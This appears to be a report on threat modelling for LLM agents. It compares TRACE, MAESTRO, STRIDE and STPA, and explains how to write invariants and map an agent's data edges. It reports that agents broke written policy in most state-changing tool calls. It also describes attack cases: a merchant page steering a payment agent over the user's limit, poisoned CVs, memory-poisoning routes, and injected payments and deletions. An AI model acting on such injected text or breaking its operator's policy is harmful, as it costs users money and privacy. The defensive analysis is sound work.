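The work has seven steps, and a reviewer must approve the result of each one except the second before the team continues.

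1. The team sets the scope, collects its sources and records what is missing.
2. It extracts possible actors, roles, assets, invariants and flows from the sources.
3. It builds the model from the five types of object, and marks anything without a source as an assumption.
4. It uses STRIDE to find threats across the components, flows, roles and edges, and ranks them.
5. It draws attack trees for the highest-ranked threats, breaking each attacker's goal into the conditions that would make it possible.
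6. It looks for groups of actors who could cause harm by working together.
7. It writes a report with recommendations and open questions.

Beyer separates authorisation from authority. Authorisation is a check on one action, such as whether an account may read a file. Authority is what someone in a role can bring about with all the actions open to them. He argues that other methods mostly cover people who act without permission, although much of the worst damage now comes from people who have it. One of his examples is the theft of $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. Attackers altered the web page where staff approved transactions, and staff who had permission to approve them signed one that sent the money to the attackers.

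The same distinction helps the team find the hiring agent's leak fairly directly. Every permission check passes, but asking what the agent can cause reveals that it can show a candidate what the interviewers wrote. The sixth step could also matter where one agent proposes an action and another approves it. If both run on the same model and read the same poisoned CV, the second agent's approval is hardly an independent check.

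Beyer applies TRACE to rule systems, technical systems and whole organisations, but he did not design it for agents. He mentions AI-agent control policies only as one item in a list of possible rule systems, and he does not work through an agent example. He gives TRACE full marks in every category of a comparison with nine older methods, but he chose the categories to bring out problems in organisations like the ones he works with. A different set might have included speed or ease of learning, where TRACE would do worse.

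### MAESTRO's seven layers

MAESTRO, by contrast, is specifically for AI agents and divides an agent system into seven layers. Huang (2025) published it in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* through the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

| Layer | What it covers | In the hiring company |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The model itself | The model that the company rents |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document stores and retrieval | The CVs and the interviewers' notes |
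| 3. Agent frameworks | The software for building agents | The harness |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and cloud accounts | The company's cloud account |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Testing and monitoring | The log of tool calls |
| 6. Security and compliance | Protection that cuts across the other layers | The approval of outgoing emails |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | The applications where agents meet users and one another | Email, the calendar and the candidates |

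The team sorts its components into the layers, then uses each layer's threat list to find the threats that apply. Next it looks for threats that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the servers at layer 4 and plants false data at layer 2, which corrupts the next version of the model at layer 1. The team then rates each threat by likelihood and impact, plans and implements defences, and keeps watching for new threats. It ends up with a list of threats sorted by layer and a plan for dealing with the most serious ones.

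The search across layers is the part most likely to catch the hiring agent's leak, which takes data from layer 2 out through layer 7. Huang lists data leakage between layers as a threat. But the layers group components by type of technology rather than by how much they are trusted. The CVs, which strangers write, are in the same layer as the notes, so a team that went through the layers one at a time could miss the most important boundary in the system, the one that keeps strangers from seeing the notes.

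MAESTRO's lists contain about 50 threats, so it is partly a control catalogue with a procedure attached. Layer 7 has thirteen of them, including fake marketplace ratings and manipulated prices, which do not concern a company with one agent of its own. Huang names prompt injection only later, in a separate discussion of conversational agents.

### A test on payment agents

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, August 2026) applies MAESTRO to the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's design for agents that shop and pay on a user's behalf. The protocol relies on mandates, which are signed records of what the user authorised. The signatures protect a mandate from later changes, but they do not cover the product descriptions, tool results or messages that the agent read before drafting it.

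In one attack, a user asks an agent to buy a camera for no more than $50. A recent change to the agent's instructions has made it too willing to accept exceptions. The merchant writes on the product page that the purchase may need up to $80 of "headroom", and the merchant's tool returns a price range without naming a payee. The agent drafts a mandate for up to $80, payable to anyone. The user sees no warning and approves it, and the merchant charges $80. Every signature is valid, yet the agent has broken the obvious invariant that it never spends more than the user's limit.

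Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats and checked them against five ways of deploying the protocol. The simplest has one shopping agent and one merchant agent. The others add separate tool servers for each side, split each agent into several sub-agents, put a marketplace in front of the real sellers, or have both sides share a tool server. The researchers counted a deployment as a new type only if it exposed a threat that the existing types did not. With a shared tool server, for instance, an attacker who takes over that server can influence both the buyer and the seller. A company cannot rely on a threat model of the protocol alone, because some threats depend on how the company connects the parts.

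To check their list, the researchers used STRIDE-GPT, an open-source tool that uses a language model to draft a STRIDE analysis from a system description. They ran it once for each deployment, which produced 124 threat scenarios. They then used another language model to compare these with the 48 threats on their list, and checked the matches it proposed. STRIDE-GPT fully covered 19 of the threats and partly covered 13. Two outside experts reviewed the remaining 16 and, after settling one difference, agreed that all were valid and separate.

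This figure measures how far STRIDE-GPT's output overlaps with a list that the researchers wrote, not how complete that output is. Nobody knows how many threats the protocol has. The result would be 32 out of 48 whether the true number were 50 or 500, because a threat that both the researchers and the tool missed could not appear in the comparison. All 124 of the tool's scenarios matched something on the list, which is mildly reassuring about the list's coverage. But the researchers and the tool worked from the same description of the protocol and its security properties, which may have increased the agreement. The researchers also ran the tool only once per deployment, so they could not tell how much its answers vary between runs.

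STRIDE-GPT at least partly covered eight of the nine threats about false signing authority, but only three of the seven about missing or misleading records. This is surprising because repudiation is one of STRIDE's own threat types.

The study also tested whether different people would rate the threats alike. The researchers scored each threat by averaging two scores out of ten, one for the attack's technical severity and one for how much the agent's features make it worse. They then subtracted 3% because they had demonstrated the attacks only in a laboratory. The misleading product page, for example, scored (8.3 + 6.5) ÷ 2 × 0.97 = 7.2, just inside the High band, which starts at 7.0. Eight raters from universities and industry used the same scoring guide to rate 15 threats each, without seeing the resulting scores. In 111 of the 120 ratings, their answers put the threat in the same band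 as the original rater's.

A detailed scoring guide can make severity ratings fairly repeatable. The wide bands helped, since Medium runs from 4.0 to 6.9 and two raters can disagree on several questions and still both give a Medium rating. The raters could also agree and be wrong, because a mistake in the guide would affect all eight of them in the same way. The guide does not account for a company's own invariants, so a leak of interviewers' notes would score the same for a company that keeps them confidential as for one that regularly publishes them.

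### Drafting with language models

Given a written description, STRIDE-GPT produced two thirds of the threats on an expert list, which makes it a low-effort way to start. *ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) is designed to automate more of the work. It adds a seventh threat type to STRIDE for attacks specific to AI agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe use of tools. Several models that can read images propose threats from a diagram of the system, and another model combines their answers into a single threat model.

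The evidence for ASTRIDE is thin. Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 automatically generated diagrams and evaluated the system mostly by showing examples of its answers before and after training. One model found only prompt injection before training, and afterwards also found poisoned context and unsafe tool use. That is an improvement, but the researchers designed the new threat type to cover these same threats. The models also show signs of overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new ones. The paper does not report how many real threats the system misses or how many false ones it reports, so a team cannot judge how reliable it is.

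Beyer is more cautious. TRACE teams may use language models to read documents, suggest threats, draft attack trees and look for gaps, but they treat all model output as provisional until a person has reviewed it. They must link each claim to a source, rewrite it as an assumption, record it as an open question or delete it. People make the final decisions on invariants, severity, whether an attack would work, which groups might collude and what to recommend. Beyer admits that reviewers may still approve a convincing draft too easily.

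The rule on invariants should hold however good models become. A model may notice that interviewers' notes are sensitive, but the company has to decide whether candidates may see them, and it is responsible for the consequences. The rule on severity is easier to question. If eight people with a scoring guide mostly reach the same band, a model with the same guide might too, and someone could test that. Even so, a person should probably check any threat that scores close to a boundary between bands, as the misleading product page did.

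### Matching the method to the team

A small team new to threat modelling will probably do best with STRIDE per element, as long as it writes its invariants first and then follows the data they protect, much as the eSTRIDE team did. A language model can write a first draft, but the team should expect to throw some of it away. Any entry that nobody can turn into a realistic attack should go on a separate list of questions, so that it doesn't make the threat model look more thorough than it is.

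Teams that train their own models, or depend heavily on outside models and data, have more reason to use the asset-centred method, since it requires them to write down what they assume about each outside component. PASTA suits a company with security staff and enough time to connect technical threats to business losses. MAESTRO works best as a second pass, in which a team with several agents or suppliers checks whether the team has missed a whole part of the system. LINDDUN, which is organised much like STRIDE but covers privacy threats, is a sensible addition for a team concerned mainly about people's privacy.

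TRACE is worth the effort when an agent shares power with employees, suppliers or other agents and a mistake would be very expensive. It needs a senior reviewer at six points, and a three-person company is unlikely to have one. But any team can ask what each actor can cause, as TRACE does, and that question alone might have been enough for the hiring company.

Beyer acknowledges that TRACE still lacks a controlled test, and he expects that different analysts would sometimes rank the same threats differently. For future work, he proposes measuring how often analysts agree on the invariants and the rankings, and comparing TRACE with STRIDE alone on threats from people who act within their permissions.

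## Writing down the invariants

Every method in the previous section works better once a team knows what must not break, but few explain how to determine that. Safety engineering has a procedure for it called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which is common in aviation and in work on self-driving vehicles. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it for engineers who want to use it on real projects.

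STPA starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when every component does its job. Leveson and Thomas give the example of car ferries in Washington State. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The ferry's motion triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. The hiring agent's leak similarly came from two tools that both worked.

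Young and Leveson later extended the method to security under the name STPA-Sec, as *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) describes. Researchers have also begun applying it to the most advanced AI systems, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026).

### From people to constraints

The part of STPA that produces invariants has four steps.

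1. The team lists the people affected, including those who never use the system.
2. It asks what each of them values and turns each answer into a loss. A loss is any harm to something people value that they would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private information.
3. For each loss, it looks for hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are at their worst.
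4. It inverts each hazard to get a constraint, which is a condition the system must satisfy to prevent the hazard. A constraint on the whole system is an invariant under another name.

The builders of a system can control its hazards, but whether a hazard leads to a loss also depends on things they can't control. A chemical plant's engineers can control whether the plant releases toxic gas, but not where the wind carries it. Likewise, the builders of an agent can control what an email contains, but they can't stop a colleague who should never have received it from reading it.

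*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts these steps to an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. The first two rows of the table follow the paper's analysis, and the last develops a risk the paper only mentions.

| Person affected | Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Colleagues learn about the user's health | An email contains details of an event that its recipient is not attending | An email contains details only of events that its recipient is attending |
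| Other attendees | They turn up at the wrong time | An event has moved and an attendee has not heard | Whenever the agent moves an event, every attendee receives the new time |
| The user | The user misses an important meeting | An event is at a time the user never agreed to | The agent moves an event only to a time the user has approved |

Leveson and Thomas advise teams to keep the list of hazards to about seven to ten, and not to name individual components in it. "The email filter fails" is a possible cause of a hazard, and a team that writes it down as the hazard tends to overlook the other causes.

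The full method goes on to draw who or what controls each part of the system, then examines every command. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context. STPA has four types, which for the calendar agent might look like this:

- The agent fails to act when it should, for example by moving a meeting without emailing the attendees.
- It acts when it should not, for example by emailing a colleague the title of a private appointment.
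- It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order, for example by announcing a new time before the user has approved it.
- It stops too soon or continues too long. This applies only to actions with a duration, such as sharing a calendar through a link that stays open after the meeting.

A team worried about leaks would probably think only of the second type. Checking all four types for every tool is tedious, but language models can help. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha et al., 2026) presents an analysis tool that creates an empty slot for each combination of action and type. The model must either fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, so no combination is skipped by accident.

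Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison made by 2018, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, plus others. These comparisons are weak evidence that STPA will do as well on LLM agents, because they predate such agents and Leveson created the method. Doshi and colleagues do not compare STPA with other methods, but their study is still useful because it follows one agent from a loss to a rule that software can check.

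### The calendar agent

The agent in the example has three tools. One lists all the user's events with their details, another changes an event, and the third sends email. The user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, from noon to 1 p.m. the next day. The appointment clashes with a work meeting with Bob, so the agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then emails the user's colleagues about the change and mentions the appointment. Nobody attacked the system, and each tool worked as intended.

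Doshi and colleagues begin with two requirements. A notification should contain only essential details of the event, with no private information unless the user authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it should promptly tell all the other attendees. They want a guarantee, which a second language model screening outgoing emails for sensitive details would not provide. They object that someone would have to anticipate the problem first, and that the screening model could still miss what an appointment title reveals. It could also block harmless emails.

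People can understand these requirements, but software cannot verify them. Doshi and colleagues therefore refine each into a specification. The privacy requirement becomes an information-flow rule, which restricts where data can go:

- All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it.
- Anything derived from private information is at least as private.
- The user can confirm or change what counts as private.
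- No email may contain data that is private with respect to its recipient.

The notification requirement becomes an ordering rule: each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

After the refinement, a checker no longer has to judge whether "treatment" is a sensitive word. It only has to look up who is attending each event, which the calendar already records. Bob isn't attending the appointment, so its title cannot be sent to him. The refinement also loses some meaning, because "promptly" has become a rule about order. An agent could satisfy that rule by moving a meeting on Monday and sending the emails on Friday, as long as it did nothing in between.

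Doshi and colleagues then sort the possible flows into four tiers of enforcement.

| Tier | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | The system always refuses the flow | Private event details going into an email |
| Require | The flow must happen | One email to each attendee after a change |
| Allow | The flow goes ahead without asking the user | The first notification to each attendee |
| Confirm | The user decides | An email that may need to include private information |

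A developer can use the tiers to choose how much freedom to give the agent. A cautious developer might block all email after the agent has listed the user's events. Another might hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes an email, or allow only emails that follow an approved template. A developer could also require confirmation for emails to outside recipients but not to colleagues. Software separate from the agent enforces these rules, checking each tool call before it runs.

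To apply the rules, that software needs a record of which data is private and which tools can send data out. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP tool carry labels for at least three things: what the tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The system could then block any data labelled "private" from reaching a tool labelled "external write". If possible personal information is labelled "unsure", the system could ask the user.

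The standard does not work this way yet. A Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post from March describes the existing labels as hints, which software must not trust unless it trusts the server that sent them. The post also argues that if a label is useful only when it is true, it belongs in a system that can enforce it rather than among the hints. GitHub and OpenAI had drafted a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, but it is not on the protocol's list of accepted and final proposals, which has entries as late as October 2026. Teams that write their own tools can already add such labels in private fields, which the protocol allows.

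### What the Alloy check proves

Doshi and colleagues tested the logic of their rules in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They described the steps an agent can take, the tools, and the labelled messages, and defined a condition called "private leak", which is true whenever private data reaches a tool that should not have it. Alloy's analyser then searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for one that made the condition true.

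The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data into an outside email when the rules were absent, and found none when they were in place. With the rules, the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and notify the attendees. This matters because rules that blocked everything would also prevent every leak.

The check shows that the rules are sufficient within the model. Because the search covers every sequence, the result does not depend on the LLM making good choices. But it does depend on several assumptions about the real system:

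- Every label is correct. If a tool labels the appointment "public", the rules let it through.
- The checking software sees every tool call, and the tools do only what their descriptions allow.
- Users read what they are confirming.
- No leak needs more steps than the longest sequence in the search, whose length the paper does not give.

The assumption about labels is the hardest to satisfy. The Alloy model gives each message a label, but in a real agent all the user's events are in the context together when the LLM writes to Bob, so a strict reading of the rule about derived information would make even "the meeting is now at 3" private. A developer might therefore hide the unrelated events before the LLM writes the message. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the checking software, so they had no figures on how often it would stop legitimate work.

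### Four tests of a good invariant

An invariant should name specific data or a specific action. Leveson and Thomas ban the word "unsafe" from hazard descriptions because a hazard is supposed to define what "unsafe" means. Language models also write constraints that leave "safe" undefined. Tetteh and colleagues list one such constraint, "the system should be safe", among the faults of AI-assisted safety tools because it is too vague to test.

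You should also be able to tell when an invariant has been broken, ideally from records that the agent cannot alter. A record of the user pressing a button would be enough to check "The user approved the new time", but the agent's own note of the approval would not.

An invariant should apply no matter what causes the violation, as the online shop's invariants do. It should also leave out solutions because, as Leveson and Thomas warn, naming a solution too early can lead people to overlook a better one.

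Finally, something outside the model should be able to enforce the invariant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 14 policy layers in products and found that five relied on the model to obey written instructions. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave an agent running on a fairly small model an airline's policy in its instructions and had it deal with simulated customers. Of the tool calls that changed something, such as a booking, 66.3% broke the policy. When separate software checked each call against rules drawn from the same policy, the figure fell to 2.6%. A larger model might well break the policy less often, but its owner would still be relying on the model to follow it.

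### Rewriting three weak statements

"The agent must be safe" is too vague because it doesn't specify any data or action. The team can replace it by going back to the losses and writing a specific invariant for each. For the calendar agent, one of these is "The agent changes only events that its user organises, and only to times the user has approved."

An invariant is more useful when it states what an attacker must not achieve, for example "The agent sends email only to attendees of the event it has just changed." A tester can check this by comparing the addresses with the attendee list, without deciding whether any text was an injection. "No prompt injection" names a cause instead, and is difficult to check. Siu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that identical text can be a legitimate task or an attack, depending on who wrote it and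 what the user wanted. An instruction to delete a file, for example, might be part of a cleanup that the user requested. Even a perfect defence against injection would not have protected the user whose appointment leaked, because nobody injected anything.

The rule "Do not share sensitive data" does not define what is sensitive or who may see it. A usable version for this agent is "An email contains details only of events that its recipient is attending, unless the user has approved that exact email." The words "that exact email" prevent the agent from treating an earlier approval as permission for something else. In Yu and colleagues' software, each approval likewise covers one attempt, so the agent has to ask again before retrying a failed action.

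### Families of invariants

A team that has written three invariants about leaks may not notice that it has none about anything else. Sorting the invariants into families makes the omission visible.

| Family | What must hold | Example for the calendar agent |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Data reaches only people entitled to it | An email contains details only of events its recipient is attending |
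| Integrity of stored instructions | Only authorised people change what the agent will later follow | Nothing in an invitation alters the agent's saved preferences |
| Bounded authority | The agent's actions stay within fixed limits | The agent changes only events its user organises |
| Approval | Certain actions wait for a particular person | The agent moves an event only to a time the user has approved |
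| Attribution | Someone can trace each action to its source | A log the agent cannot edit links every change to the request behind it |
| Recovery | People can limit or undo the damage | The user can restore any changed event for 30 days |

The integrity of stored instructions deserves attention as well as confidentiality, because one sentence planted in them can affect every later task. Teams tend to think of confidentiality first, but Microsoft includes the integrity of instructions, prompts and contextual data in its list of assets.

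Attribution supports the other families, since a team cannot recognise a breach that left no trace. Microsoft recommends tracing failures to specific inputs, agents, tools or data sources. But logs can leak. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a design that guarantees a faithful record of every decision but does not cover that record's confidentiality. The calendar agent's log would contain the appointment's title, so the confidentiality invariant has to cover the log.

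Recovery invariants use the "if the hazard occurs, then" form, which Leveson and Thomas also use, to require that someone detect the hazard and limit the loss. They suit actions that people can reverse. The user can move a meeting back to noon but can't make Bob forget what he has read, so confidentiality has to depend mostly on prevention.

### From a sentence to a working rule

A clear policy sentence can still turn into a bad rule. Yu and colleagues used a language model to draft rules from written policies, then checked whether each rule could work with the tools available. The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the drafts for an airline and 13% for a retailer. The retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The draft rule banned all tools until the customer had logged in, including the two tools that look customers up to log them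 in, so no conversation could have got past the first step.

Other rules ran without errors but did the wrong thing. A phone company's policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills, the only bills for which the agent should request payment. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rule over records of earlier conversations. It would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks that the agent had completed successfully. A team can test a rule on its own logs in the same way before turning it on.

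*ActPlane* (2026) reports that a coding agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies into rules that an operating system could enforce, at about three cents each. All 607 compiled, but this shows only that the software accepted them. An enforcement system will apply an invariant even if it is badly written, so someone who understands the original policy should compare it with what the rule actually blocks.

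### Properties that depend on meaning

Some invariants are hard to write formally because they contain words such as "sensitive" or "harmful", whose meaning depends on the situation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, formal policy languages cannot express such words.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, contextual integrity, offers a partial solution. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. *Capable but Careless* (2026) explains that privacy is violated when a flow breaks those norms, not whenever someone sends sensitive text. For example, it can be appropriate to send a patient's diagnosis to a doctor but not to an employer. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists five things that describe a flow: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the condition under which it passes. A team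 that fills in all five has usually replaced "sensitive" with something more exact. In the calendar example, the agent may send Bob the title of the user's appointment only if the user approves.

Explicit norms help even when a model has to make the judgement. *PrivacyFlow* cites a test with 44,000 synthetic dialogues and emails, in which models judged flows markedly better when they were given the relevant norm. Without such help, even recent models can overshare. In *AgentCIScope* (2026), an agent running GPT-6 Astra broke contextual integrity much as the hiring agent did, while sending a job candidate an update drawn from an employer's emails and documents. The agents in that study protected obvious identifiers, such as credit card numbers, far better than information like personal preferences.

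Another approach is to replace the judgement with a fact that software can look up, as Doshi and colleagues did with the attendee list. Such a check can allow harmful actions and block legitimate ones. Yu and colleagues allowed an agent to act only on targets that the user had named. In one test, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address that the user had named for a different purpose, and no rule stopped it. In two other tests, the rule let the agent delete files 1 and 2 on an attacker's orders because those numbers appeared in the user's request as list numbering. The same kind of rule stopped every attack on a simulated Slack workspace, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Much of the work there involved following links and messaging channels that the agent had read about but the user had not named.

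Teams also have to decide which invariants software can check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) asked four language models to sort rules into those that a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgement. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, but their shared verdict on an agent's own rules was right only 83% of the time because they made the same mistakes. The paper recommends writing the check and testing it. The check should read only fields that the agent cannot write, and its result should change when those fields change but not when only the record's wording does.

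When no check passes, the team can ask a person to decide or let a model judge. A model's judgement may be good enough for many purposes, but the team should record that it has no guarantee.

### Agents whose tasks nobody knows in advance

Doshi and colleagues deliberately chose an agent with a single job. They argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because nobody can state precise requirements for such a wide range of tasks. An email to a stranger is a breach for the calendar agent, but a user might ask a general assistant to write one.

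Some researchers define security relative to whatever the user has asked for. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an agent to a compiler, the program that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions. They propose that an agent is secure when its actions faithfully carry out the user's intent. Siu and colleagues break the idea into four properties:

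- The agent pursues only authorised objectives.
- Each of its actions serves those objectives.
- Its instructions come from authenticated sources.
- Information stays within the permitted boundaries.

To check these properties, software would have to determine which input caused each action, where that input came from and what the agent's goal was. Siu and colleagues describe these capabilities as idealised functions of perfect software and do not claim that anyone can build them. The boundaries on information are the most practical of the four to check because they resemble ordinary access permissions.

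Limits inferred from the user's request can fail when the request leaves out a necessary detail. Yu and colleagues tested Progent, which had a language model write a new policy for each task, on simulated banking tasks under attack. It reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining successes came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which do not name an account, so a policy based on the request could not exclude the attacker's account. A fixed rule stopped all payments to the attacker by allowing payments only to accounts the user had named or dealt with before. It also refused one legitimate bill, whose account number appeared only in the bill itself. Yu and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system and could run only its automatic version, but the explanation for the remaining attacks is convincing whatever the exact figures.

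A general-purpose agent can therefore still have useful invariants, provided they do not depend on the task. A company can forbid the agent to mix two users' data, spend above a limit without approval, or change its own saved instructions. These rules will not catch every misuse, and a company that needs tighter limits should consider splitting the agent into several with narrower jobs.

### Invariants that conflict

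The calendar agent's two specifications can conflict. For example, a cautious developer might block all email once the agent has listed the user's events. The agent has to list them to find the clash with Bob's meeting, so after moving the meeting it can't send Bob the required notification. Ordinary software could instead send him a fixed message containing only the new time, so that the LLM never writes the email.

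Rules that are each fine alone can also conflict. Yu and colleagues constructed a pair in which each rule blocked the tool that would have satisfied the other. Their automatic checks, which look at one rule at a time, accepted both. A team can often find such deadlocks by tracing an ordinary task through all the rules together. If no sequence of steps completes the task, the team has to change a rule or drop the task.

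STPA helps with that choice because each constraint traces back to a loss, and the people affected can rank the losses. Most users would probably accept a late notice to Bob to keep their medical history private. The team should write the decision into the invariants, for example "If the agent cannot notify the attendees without revealing another event, it leaves the meeting where it is and asks the user." Otherwise the LLM will settle the conflict, perhaps differently each time.

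### Invariants nobody thought of

An enforcement system can enforce only the invariants it is given. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a policy can be executable and still be incomplete. In its banking tests, the rules allowed payments to anyone the user had paid before. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent paid one of these payees at the attacker's request. The payments broke no rules and the attacker gained nothing, but the user lost money they had never asked to send.

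Language models can suggest some of what people miss, though the choice of model matters. Tetteh and colleagues had models analyse the design of a safety tool and counted how many of eight known governance principles they recovered. A strong pair of models found all eight, and a weaker pair found three. The test covered only known principles, so even a perfect score doesn't rule out others that everyone missed.

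STPA includes a check for missing hazards that doesn't require a list of known answers. Every unsafe control action should trace to a hazard, so if someone feels sure that an action is dangerous but cannot connect it to any hazard on the list, the list is probably incomplete. For example, a reviewer might object to the calendar agent emailing 400 attendees every time a meeting moves by five minutes. The emails reveal nothing private and the ordering rule requires them, so the team needs either a new invariant about how often the agent may interrupt people or a good reason not to add one.

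## Mapping the system and its edges

The hiring company wants to keep interviewers' notes and other candidates' details out of everything a candidate receives. To find out where that invariant could fail, it has to know every route by which text, data or authority enters or leaves the agent. Teams usually record these routes in the kind of data-flow diagram that STRIDE uses, with an arrow for each flow.

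Even a modest system can have many data flows. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* includes a diagram from a smaller company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports for them. It has ten processes, three of which use language models, along with seven data stores, two outside parties and 27 data flows. The researchers looked for threats only around the parts that involve AI, which suited their comparison of methods. A company protecting its own system should also examine the other parts, because they feed data to the model. For instance, the form that registers new customers may fill in records that the model later reads.

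### Drawing the system as it runs

Microsoft advises teams to model the system as it actually operates, not as the design documents simplify it. A design document for the hiring agent might show one box labelled "agent" with arrows to the CVs, the notes, the email system and the calendar. That diagram would be correct, but it wouldn't show that a candidate's words and an interviewer's notes end up in the same context.

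The context is therefore the best place to start. The team runs an ordinary task, saves the full prompt that the harness sends at each step, and marks where each piece of text came from and who could have written it. Late in a task, the hiring agent's prompt might contain the company's instructions, the tool descriptions, the recruiter's request, a CV, the interviewers' notes and a candidate's message declining an interview slot. The candidate wrote two of those six pieces, but the design document mentions only one of the two.

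From there the team traces each piece of text back to the place that supplied it, then to everyone who can write there. It also traces each tool request forward to whatever the tool changes and everyone who can see the change. For the calendar tool, the forward path ends in the candidate's inbox, because the calendar service emails its invitations. Last, the team adds to the map anything that outlives a single task or alters the agent itself, such as memory, logs, credentials and new releases. It should trace a few failed tasks too, since errors and retries often take paths that successful tasks don't.

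The harness usually needs more than one box in the diagram. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) diagrams the data flow in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer. It lists seven components between the user's request and the resulting action, including a prompt builder, a tool dispatcher, a memory writer and a permission gate. All seven run with the agent's full privileges, so nothing inside the harness limits the damage from a fault in one of them. The order of the components also matters. If the harness runs an add-on's setup code before the permission gate checks it, the check comes too late, even if each component works correctly.

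Software can produce part of the map. *AgentFlow* (2026) describes a tool that uses an agent's source code to graph its components, the order in which they run and the data that passes between them. These graphs can include paths that no test took, but not settings changed on the live server. In *AgentTrails*, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) turn logs of past runs into graphs that connect each tool call to the data it used and produced. Logs cover only what has already happened, and usually not all of it. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), few log formats record retrieval, tool calls, memory, messages between agents and outside effects together. A team that can make both kinds of graph should pay most attention to any edge that appears in only one.

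A written list of edges is worth keeping beside the diagram. *Emerging Challenges* cites an experiment in which written descriptions of the system and its threats were sometimes more useful than the diagram for judging whether an analysis was complete.

Teams can also hide edges by drawing trust boundaries too widely. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight zones and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. That saves work, but it would leave the hiring company exposed if it drew one zone around its shared drive, where strangers' CVs might sit one folder away from the notes. *Every Component Passed Review*, a slide deck from the 2026 TROOPERS security conference, puts an agent's inputs, tools, memory and messages to other agents in separate zones and treats every hand-off between zones as a trust boundary. It criticises diagrams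 without trust boundaries as optimistic component diagrams.

### The edges in order

| Edge | What crosses it | Who could control it |
|---|---|---|
| User messages | Requests, attachments, pasted text | The user, anyone who has taken over the account, and the author of anything pasted |
| Retrieved documents | CVs, web pages, search results | Anyone who can write to the source |
| Tool results | Data, file names, error messages | The tool's operator and the authors of the data |
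| Tool descriptions | Instructions for using each tool | The tool's developer and anyone who can update it |
| Memory writes and reads | Facts and preferences kept for later | Anyone whose text was in the context when the agent saved them |
| Credentials | Passwords, keys, access tokens | Whoever issues them and any component that can read them |
| Messages between agents | Tasks, summaries, results | The other agent and the authors of whatever it read |
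| Outbound network traffic | Emails, web requests, links, images | Anyone who can influence what the model writes |
| Human approvals | A description going out, a decision coming back | Whoever writes the description, and the person deciding |
| Releases | New prompts, models and settings | Developers, suppliers and anyone who can edit the files |

A login proves who sent a **user message**, but not who wrote it. When a recruiter pastes in a candidate's email and asks for a reply, the candidate's text arrives with the recruiter's authority. **Retrieved documents** pose a similar problem, because the company owns the folder of CVs but strangers write the CVs. For **tool results**, the team has to distinguish the tool from the data it returns, since a reliable calendar service can still return a message that a candidate typed.

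**Tool descriptions** belong on the system map. The model reads them before it chooses a tool, so whoever writes a description can influence that choice. They are easy to leave off because developers think of them as documentation. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found that 775 of 2,214 servers (35%) had at least one tool whose description did not match its code. In about a quarter of the mismatches, the description left out a side effect. A team should therefore draw a tool's edges from its code or observed behaviour.

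*Exposed by Design* (2026) names other MCP edges that older threat models do not cover. A server can request generated text from the agent's own model (sampling) or information from the user (elicitation). It can also change what a tool does after the user has approved it, so the description the team reviewed may differ from the one the model later receives.

**Memory** needs separate arrows for writes and reads, because they may happen weeks apart. *ChatGPT*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, explores three routes by which an attacker's text could get into ChatGPT's memory: connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. Each route needs its own arrow into memory, and memory needs an arrow into every later conversation. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents a tool that records where text came from when the agent saves it and restores that record when the agent reads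 the text again. Across 400 test scenarios, the tool found 93.5% of the flows from a marked source to a marked destination, and 92.1% of the flows it reported were real. The researchers built the scenarios themselves, so the tool may do less well on other agents.

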